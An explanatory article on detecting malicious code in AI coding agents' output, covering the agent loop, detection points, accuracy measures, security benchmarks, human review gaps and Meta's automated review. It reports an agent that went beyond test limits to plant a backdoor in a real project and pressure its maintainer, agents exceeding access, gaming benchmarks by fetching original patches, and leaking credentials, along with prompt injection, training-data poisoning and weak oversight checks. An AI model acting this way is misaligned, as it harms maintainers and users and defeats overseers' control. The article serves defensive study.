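# Detecting malicious code in the step-by-step output of AI coding agents

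## What is being looked for, and when can it be caught?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write and change software at a person's request. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the results on its own, whereas a chatbot returns text for someone to copy. An agent can make dozens of small edits in a single session, and any one of them could contain code that harms the people who later run it. Detecting malicious code in an agent's output means finding that code early enough to prevent the harm. The field borrows from code review, malware scanning and the vetting of public software packages. Unlike in those fields, every step an agent takes passes through a program that can inspect the step and refuse it.

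### How a coding agent works

That program is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes it, the harness keeps a history of the session and sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. If the model's reply contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format to use one of the tools, the harness executes it, appends the output to the history and queries the model again. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness gives it to the user as the final answer and the loop ends. The loop is simple enough that Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, wrote one for a small research agent in 18 lines of Python.

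The model emits text, and only the harness can turn that text into an edited file or a running command, so a check can always run between the request and its effect. The model retains nothing between queries, as Valente notes, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs. The harness therefore holds a record, useful for detection, of what the model has read and requested, including any text from other people's files and web pages.

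### From prompt to release

Anthropic's guide for developers follows one small task through the loop. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The agent runs the project's tests and gets three failures. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. In a working project, someone then commits the change, opens a pull request, merges it and ships it in a release. Between the first generated word and the release, a checker has more and more evidence to examine, but stopping the change takes more work. The commands the agent runs along the way, such as the tests, are an exception to this pattern.

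The first chance to catch malicious code is in-stream detection, which means scanning the model's output while the model is still generating it. A model produces its output as tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word, and a program can read them as they arrive (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The contents of a tool call can arrive in chunks in the same way. Stopping at this point loses a few seconds and the tokens already paid for, and no file has changed. But the checker has only part of the code, so it may see the start of a line that opens a network connection without the address or the reason for connecting.

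Once the model has finished requesting a file edit, the harness has the file's name and all of the new text. It can then run a hook, a check that, as *YUL* (2026) stresses, runs without relying on the model's judgement. If the hook blocks the edit, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. An edit can also be undone if it is rejected only after it has been made. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and the user can restore the copy. But a check that sees only one edit may miss its purpose, which can depend on several other edits.

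After editing a file, an agent may rerun the tests with `npm test`. A checker that receives only this command has no sign of harm to detect, but the command executes the file the agent just edited. If the edit contained a harmful line, that line can take effect on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions, before there is a commit to review. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) treats this as the way agents worsen an older danger, since an agent may write malicious code and run it almost at the same time. Refusing a command before it runs means only that the agent has to retry. Damage is harder to undo after the command has run. Claude Code's rewind function does not cover files changed by shell commands, as Anthropic warns, and it cannot reach databases or other remote systems. If a password has left the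 machine, its owner has to replace it.

A commit records the change in the project's version history. The checker now gets a diff (the lines that the change adds and removes) and a short message describing the change. A developer can easily discard a commit that is still on their own machine, but removing it is harder after a push to a shared server. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that even after someone rewrites the history, the old commits can remain accessible in other people's copies of the project and through any pull requests that refer to them.

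The pull request proposes adding the change to the main code. It gives a reviewer, human or automated, the first chance to examine the whole change, along with its description, test results and surrounding code. Rejecting the change takes the reviewer's time and causes some delay, but no customer has received it yet. The reviewer often lacks the agent's prompt, the pages it read and the commands it ran. The combined diff can also omit something that one commit added and a later one removed. For that reason, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a specification for protecting software between its source code and its users, calls for every commit in a sequence to go through the same process.

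After the merge, a checker can analyse or run the whole program, and can see how the change interacts with everyone else's. But colleagues download the main code and build on it, so stopping malicious code at this stage means reverting the change, repairing whatever depends on it and finding out who has already run it.

After release, a checker can install the finished package on an isolated machine and observe what it does. *Introducing OpenSSF's Malicious Packages Repository* (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023) describes how the Package Analysis project of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, does this with new packages from public registries, recording the commands they run and their network traffic. This is about the strongest evidence available, but it comes when strangers can already install the package. On the JavaScript registry npm, publishers can never change a published version,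 and the registry restricts withdrawal. In the first 72 hours, for instance, they can withdraw a package only if no other package in the registry depends on it. The publisher can issue a clean version but cannot remove the bad one from the computers that have installed it.

### A flaw or an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. The definitions collected by the US standards agency NIST cover flaws, weaknesses and exposures, regardless of intent. Malicious code is code that someone added on purpose to do harm, and Brown and Harush Kadouri distinguish the two by this intent.

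Code does not show whether a flaw was intentional. Suppose the agent's repair of auth.ts accepts expired logins because a comparison is reversed. This is a vulnerability if the model made a mistake, but a backdoor (hidden code that gives someone access the owner did not grant) if somebody had the comparison reversed to get in later with an old login. The file is identical in both cases. SLSA calls an attack disguised as an innocent change a "bugdoor" and says that it does not currently address the threat.

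The ambiguity also runs the other way, since some honest code looks like theft. Programs read many of their settings from environment variables, named values that the operating system supplies when a program starts. Some hold dull facts such as the name of a region. Others hold passwords and access keys. Consider this line:

```
fetch("https://in.example.com/v1", { method: "POST", body: process.env.APP_KEY });
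```

A line of code that sends the value of the variable APP_KEY to an outside server can be legitimate or malicious. It may be a normal part of a telemetry feature, which reports how people use a program and how well it runs. APP_KEY may then be an identifier that an analytics company issued to its customer, and the server may be that company's. In auth.ts, however, APP_KEY may be the secret that protects every user's login, and the server may belong to someone the project has never dealt with. The same line would then be data exfiltration, the sending of private data to a place it should not go. Static analysis, which checks code without running it, can find every such line in a project, but telling the two cases apart also requires knowing what the variable holds, whose server it is and what the user requested.

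OSV's *MAL-2026-15829* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, describes a Python package with the reassuring name telemetry-helper. When a program loaded it, the package sent the computer's name, the user's name and every environment variable to an anonymous web inbox. The entry cites the context as well as the sending itself: the inbox had no connection with any declared publisher, users could not opt out, and the transfer served no function that the package advertised. OpenSSF (2023), which maintains the collection of reports that this entry belongs to, gives the general rule that telemetry is not malicious on its own but can be if it steals sensitive data or provides remote access.

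A checker has to judge purpose but cannot observe it directly, so in practice people judge by effects and circumstances. Under OpenSSF's working definition, which does not mention intent, a package is malicious if using it would call for an incident response or if it leaks an identifier that helps with a follow-up attack. The package must also break the registry's terms or reasonably warrant removal. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), on scanners for agents' add-ons, has similar review instructions. They exempt transfers that the task requires, and reviewers must identify a recipient or purpose before calling anything exfiltration. Reviewers must not reject an add-on for a vulnerability alone or invent an attacker to exploit it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), on malicious Python packages, breaks code down into sequences of actions, such as creating a network connection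 or sending a web request, and pairs the actions with the intentions behind them. Its training material deliberately includes harmless code that existing tools easily mistake for an attack.

The owner will want to fix a dangerous line whether it is accidental or malicious, but the distinction matters because malicious code also calls for a search, since whoever planted one piece may have planted others. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that a serious attack can fit into one or two lines almost anywhere in a program.

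### How harmful code gets in

The most ordinary route is a mistake by the model, which may not know the safe way to do something or may misjudge what the user would permit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness. A checker looking for exfiltration should still have stopped the upload, even though nobody meant any harm.

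In a prompt injection, an attacker who needs no access to the project hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a web page might tell the agent to post the project's passwords to some address "for validation". If the agent follows the instructions, its harmful action won't match the user's innocent request, and a checker that has both can look for the mismatch.

A tampered model is harder to trace. If someone has interfered with its training or replaced its files, it may write harmful code that nothing in the prompt or project explains. Vyskočil and colleagues list malicious AI tools as one risk and users' trust in a commercial vendor as another, since the vendor's service can read their prompts and files and run commands on their machines.

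When a dependency is malicious, the harmful code never appears in the diff. A dependency is somebody else's package that the project relies on, and agents can install packages themselves. The reviewer sees one new line naming the package, or perhaps only a new version number, since a package can be trustworthy for years and turn malicious in a minor upgrade. The diff may not name the malicious package at all if another package installs it as its own dependency, as happened in the telemetry-helper case.

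A hostile contributor may also use an agent to write the attack. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request won't expose the attack, because the user asked for it. People other than the contributor have to catch it later. SLSA measures a change against the intent of the software's producer rather than the submitter's, and its strictest level requires a second person's approval.

Finally, the model might pursue an aim that no user, attacker or vendor gave it. Vyskočil and colleagues call this the "evil agent" risk, and Anthropic lists it as misalignment. In this case, a checker has no planted instruction to find and no outsider to identify. The model can explain each change, but the checker cannot rely on those explanations because they come from the same model that wrote the code.

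### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever the route, a check will catch some harmful code, miss some, and raise alarms over code that is fine. Suppose that a check runs over 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, with these made-up results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Some authors instead report the share it misses, the false-negative rate, which is 10% here. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Precision is low because there are 49 times as many harmless changes as harmful ones, so even a 5% false positive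 rate produces more false alarms than real catches. Precision falls as harmful changes become rarer, and real attacks are rarer than the one in fifty used here.

A check's designer can usually improve one rate at the expense of another. A rule that flags every line sending an environment variable to an outside server will catch all thefts of that form, but it will also flag legitimate telemetry that does the same thing. Exempting well-known servers would reduce the false alarms but miss any leaks sent to those servers. In another incident that Anthropic describes, an agent tried to share a script for debugging through Gist, GitHub's service for posting snippets of text, although the user might have considered the script confidential.

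The rates also depend on what the tester counts as a case and as harmful. A case may be a single command, a whole diff or a session of several hours, and a check that does well on commands may do badly on sessions. "Harmful" may cover accidental vulnerabilities, malicious code or both. If a tool finds 90% of accidental vulnerabilities, we can't infer from this how many backdoors it would find.

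## How often do coding agents write harmful code, by accident or by design?

Researchers can measure accidental harm by giving an agent a programming task, attacking the program it writes and recording how often the attack works. They have only a handful of cases of deliberate harm, which can show that it is possible but not how often it happens.

### Flaws that nobody intended

For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of open-source C and C++ projects for the exact commits in which a developer introduced a memory-safety flaw while adding a feature. Such a flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. They restored each project to its state just before that commit and asked an agent to build the same feature, without mentioning security. They started with 4,993 known vulnerabilities and ended up with 105 usable tasks in 41 projects. They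 graded each attempt by running the project's tests, then a small program that triggers the original flaw, and finally Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to look for new flaws.

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a harness called SWE-agent, produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks. In another 53.3%, the code didn't work. In the rest, it worked but contained the old flaw or set off a new Semgrep warning. Chen and colleagues examined 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged and found that about half were harmless.

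Chen and colleagues chose each task because a developer had written a vulnerability when doing it. The benchmark shows that agents given the same tasks often make the same mistake or a new one. It doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the way the tasks were chosen guarantees that the original developers would score zero.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a missing file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the software should do. Some hidden tests then checked whether it did so, and others replayed an attack against the running program.

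The six agents in the study produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The most secure agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack for 25.1% of the tasks. That is close to the 23.8% of a year earlier, although the agents now usually produced working code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 89.1% of the tasks, but more than seven in ten of its working programs were open to attack.

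In one of the failures, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to rewrite the part of a Java program that imports uploaded archives. The specification called for reading each entry as YAML, a common text format for data. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default reader, which lets a file specify what kinds of object the program creates, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server do things its owner never intended. The agent was otherwise careful, reading eleven files for context, writing 33 checks of its own and fixing a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted reader and passed every test, but a user who only tried the import feature would not have noticed the difference.

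Agents do better with some flaws than with others. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at the memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The figure was 2.4% for tasks where an attacker could make the server send requests to forbidden addresses, and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues explain that good programmers routinely check the length of an input, but which data a customer may see is a matter of policy, which the specification didn't include. A checker will have the same problem, because it can't detect violations of an unwritten rule.

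Asking for secure code helps somewhat. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15 to 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained about one. The two weakest categories stayed near the bottom.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, looked for the cause of security flaws in the agents' behaviour. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller and less secure model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for security needs that the request left unstated. Across tasks, the difference in security correlated more strongly with the difference in planning (0.50) than with the difference in testing (0.19). These correlations can't show that more planning would have prevented the flaws.

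### How much depends on the choice of tasks

Each of these rates applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities in large projects whose fixes had changed many files and lines. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code 86.7% of the time on 48 other tasks. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.5 reached 61% on a selection from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models build the server side of web applications. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes, a set of features from real Python projects. The models also differ, but a spread this wide must come largely from differences in the tasks.

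Memory and the internet can also distort a score. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents working on SusVibes often searched online for the project's original patch, and they had to forbid it. Wu and colleagues cut off network access, but models still remembered published code. Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced a project's old code word for word, including the vulnerability. (Agents can also copy flaws from the code in front of them, the subject of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026).)

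Security benchmarks contain only tasks where the code could introduce a vulnerability, and most everyday changes offer less opportunity for one. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 ordinary issues, such as bug reports, from popular Python projects. They ran three static analysis tools on the files before and after each patch, then manually inspected the cases where at least two tools flagged a new problem. Llama 3.3, an open Meta model that was given the relevant files and not run as an agent, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about six per thousand issues. The projects' own developers introduced 12 on the same issues.

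GPT-5.4 nano, a more recent model than Llama 3.3, introduced three vulnerabilities on a subset of 2,294 issues. The developers introduced two, and these counts are too small to show a difference. Sajadi and colleagues also checked published patches from four agents on that subset and found that all four introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands had the most, with 44, but 35 of those came from three issues. The true numbers are probably higher for all of them, because the method only finds vulnerabilities that at least two scanners flag. Scanners may not detect a missing permission check, for example.

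### What agents have added to real projects

Benchmarks and collected patches leave out the developer, who may correct the agent's work or discard it. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The study ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings per 1,000 added lines. It found 0.12 for code people wrote themselves, 0.15 for code people and agents wrote together, and 0.47 for "vibe coding", where the agent writes nearly all the code.

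The fourfold difference is suggestive but has more than one possible explanation. The developers chose how to work, and they may leave the agent alone mainly on projects they care less about. The findings are also unconfirmed warnings from the same scanner that raised many false alarms in Chen and colleagues' check.

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) studied pull requests instead, using AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. AIDev ends on 1 August 2025 (*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, 2026), so it reflects agents more than a year old. The researchers selected changes to sensitive files, such as build settings, shell scripts and files that might hold passwords. They then had two language models search the added lines for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk. Measured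 against human labels on 376 changes, the models' precision was 90.8% and their recall was 77.5%.

The models flagged at least one smell in 1,563 of 4,022 pull requests, or 38.9%. This percentage overstates the danger. Of the 8,701 smells, 82.3% concerned the software supply chain, and most of those came from instructions to install a tool or package without fixing its exact version. This is a bad habit, but it does no harm until somebody publishes a malicious update. The percentage also applies only to pull requests that touched sensitive files, and without the same count for people's pull requests, we can't tell whether agents are any worse.

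Nearly all the critical findings were passwords, keys and other secrets in the code. Sakib and colleagues confirmed that 74 of the suspected secrets were genuine. People had introduced 67.6% of these while working on the agents' pull requests, and the agents had introduced the other 24. The headline rate of 38.9% therefore includes about six agent-leaked secrets per thousand pull requests. Reviewers and security tools had reported only 14 of the 74.

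### Harm on purpose

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, although nobody had asked it to attack that project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Neither condition is unusual in tests that aim to find the limit of a model's abilities, but the public doesn't get the models in this form.

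In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, came across a real open-source project with no connection to its test. It opened a pull request containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) attributes the choice of target to faulty reasoning. The agent expected that a machine inside the simulated network would install the corrupted version in an automatic update. The attempt lasted 34 hours. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the pull request.

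The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it separately on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and has since said it is introducing it. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Across 122 runs, AISI catalogued 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 from Mythos 5. By subtraction, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable rate because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. That can't fully explain the misbehavior,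 which also occurred in some runs where agents had the correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agent believed the setting was fictional.

With those reservations, the incident shows that a model can use sabotage to pursue a goal that someone else gave it. Because the request was to carry out an attack, a checker comparing the agent's actions with the request would also have needed information about which systems the agent was allowed to access.

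*Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how attackers can hijack coding agents through post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a general model to particular work. An attacker may poison a dataset that a developer uses for this training, or a checkpoint, which is a saved model file that other people download and run. Either method can let the attacker run commands on a victim's computer. This research shows that such attacks are possible, but not how many datasets or models in circulation are corrupt. Sampling agents' sessions would be a poor way to find out, because one bad checkpoint could affect everyone who uses it and nobody else.

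The hackerbot-claw campaign targeted real GitHub repositories. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, an account of that name opened 16 pull requests and two issues in nine repositories belonging to six organisations, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. The three work at Datadog, a software monitoring company that was among the targets. The security firm StepSecurity dates the start to 21 February and counts at least 12 pull requests and seven repositories. A 1 March advisory on Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, warned that the campaign had compromised several prominent open-source projects.

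The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", but a person could have written that description. The pull requests would do the same damage either way. The campaign is therefore good evidence that malicious pull requests reach real projects, but much weaker evidence about what an AI agent does without a person directing it.

The attacks could work without a maintainer accepting anything. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other tasks automatically when a pull request arrives, and the account looked for projects where a badly written task would execute text supplied by a stranger. At Datadog, the attacker's command ran 15 seconds after the second pull request opened. Datadog's automated reviewer flagged both attempts, the first within seconds, but the damage was contained because the company had given the task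 limited permissions. The attacker managed to add one harmless commit on a side branch. The account also tried prompt injection through two issues addressed to a Claude-based tool that sorts incoming reports, but Claude identified the instructions as an attack and did not follow them.

Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so even in the week of the attack, the campaign's two pull requests made up about one in 5,000. A check with a 5% false positive rate would have given Datadog's staff around 500 false alarms to review along with those two.

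## Can people keep up with reading what agents write?

Most software teams have a second person read each change before it joins the main code. Agents have made changes larger and more numerous, but the number of reviewers has not kept up. Engineers at Meta call a change a "diff" and merging it "landing". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that increase to agents. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

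*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes a smaller rise at the software company Salesforce, where code volume grew by about 30% and pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer every quarter, but the time people spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which suggests that reviewers were giving up on them. The two engineers were introducing a review tool that Salesforce had built for this problem, and they give no figures for the review times.

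### How many changes go unread

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked GitHub's records of who commented on 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev, the collection that Sakib and colleagues searched for leaked secrets. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and a person visibly took part in 15.9%.

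People's code gets about as little human review as agents' code in the same repositories. When Duma and colleagues compared the two, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. About a quarter of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were orders to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's. The remaining comments count as human review, even those that say only "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), but a careful reading by a maintainer who merges without commenting does not.

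Reviewing habits also vary by product. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 79.1% of them, they saw no reviewer ask for changes or add commits. Reviewers had done one or the other in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 from Codex. Some developers may read an agent's work before opening the pull request, which GitHub doesn't record.

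The most worrying figures may also be out of date. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed repositories over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's pull requests. However, the human reviewer is often the developer who gave the agent its task. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. For catching malicious code, it is safer to count the developer as the author, since the developer may be the attacker.

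Some unread changes matter more than others, such as changes to the files that tell GitHub Actions what to run, which the hackerbot-claw campaign targeted. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied pull requests that changed deployment files like these along with the application itself. These made up about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests from June and July 2025. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them were merged without outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. People's pull requests were reviewed 72% to 73% of the time, whether or not they changed deployment files.

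Even among contributors who couldn't change the repository themselves, agents' pull requests had 63.7% lower odds of human review than people's. For example, if reviewers look at 73% of people's pull requests, 63.7% lower odds means they look at about half of agents'. The data predate the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### How closely people read

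A recorded review is weak evidence of how carefully somebody looked. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They ordered each person's reviews from first to latest and pooled them into ten stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

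Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code and commented on it less because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out, but they have two pieces of evidence against it. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas improvements to the agents would follow the date. In the same cross-section of projects, approval of people's code fell over those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew longer.

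Agarwal and colleagues treat this result as the opposite of their own, but both can be true. More pull requests may get a human review while each review becomes lighter.

Careful readers miss defects too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 attempts at tasks in which an agent's work contained an unflagged defect. In one task, the agent mishandled refunds when totaling a member's charges, and participants needed to notice the error. In 65 of the attempts, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one before merging. Yet they did not always fix the defect, even when a check turned up evidence of it.

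Security problems are even harder to notice when nobody has asked about them. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught a security issue that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had any further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code. The study is small, and the flaws were accidental, so nobody had tried to disguise them.

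### Approving one command at a time

Besides reviewing finished pull requests, users may be interrupted dozens of times while an agent works to approve its commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

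Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

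The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Early in a session they blocked about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%. (The classifier that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show each tester the command, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

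The study has other limits. It tested commands, which are often a single cryptic line, and people may read a diff differently because they are reading it in order to judge it. The testers were not working on their own project, so a mistake would not have harmed them, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers blocked but not how many harmless ones they refused. It also sells the alternative, and it published the result in the announcement that made that alternative the default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer would catch malicious code in a pull request, but it is better evidence that a permission prompt offers little protection when it is the only check.

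Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the intended work in words, and people evidently do object to things they can follow. Many of those rejections may be about design preferences, though, and the code may not match even a sound plan.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. For most of them, the rule covered a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

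*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The `npm test` command in the earlier example has the same problem.

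In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described giving up on the information in approval prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust, which matters if a tool uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking.

Showing people fewer prompts may not help them catch an agent's unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead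 of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. These were everyday tasks, not coding, but the result suggests that people approve unwanted actions for reasons other than the number of prompts.

### How Meta lets some changes skip the reader

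Meta responded to its backlog by letting some diffs skip human review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), runs a series of checks on a diff and passes it to a human reviewer if any check fails. Adams and colleagues describe the process in detail. For example, RADAR might receive a diff that removes unused code, written by RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance.

The eligibility rules come first. RACER works from prewritten instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) and people rarely reverted or rejected its diffs. Each runbook also has a daily limit. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and anything that requires extra reviewers. When a person wrote the diff, RADAR also considers the author's role and experience and rejects certain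 files and phrases.

The diff then needs a low enough Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely it is to cause a production incident. Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping week when some teams stopped all changes for fear of an outage. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that Meta trained a version of Llama, its language model, on past diffs labeled 1 if they caused an incident and 0 if they didn't. The score is the probability the model assigns to a label of 1 for a new diff. RADAR compares this score with those of other diffs. A diff from a RACER runbook with a good record qualifies if it is among the safest 50%, and diffs from other automated sources usually need to be in the safest 20%. For a person's diff, the default is the safest 5%.

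Next, a language model reads the code itself. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, including logic errors, exposed secrets and ways to bypass a login. It can approve the diff only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the diff goes to a person.

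Deterministic checks, which do not depend on a model's judgement, are a further barrier before a diff lands. A person's diff, for example, needs acceptable results from the automatic builds and tests. An approved RACER diff lands after a delay, during which a human can still reject it. An author can land an approved diff immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the diff meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

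Meta has one shortcut, for automated edits that follow a fixed recipe, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. Its staff approve the recipe once, and the individual diffs then skip the model's review.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. People reverted the diffs it reviewed at one third of the rate for other diffs, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth. The median time a diff spent in review was 35% shorter than with human reviewers. (The paper also gives a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff, which is impossible as written, since no duration can shrink by more than 100%.)

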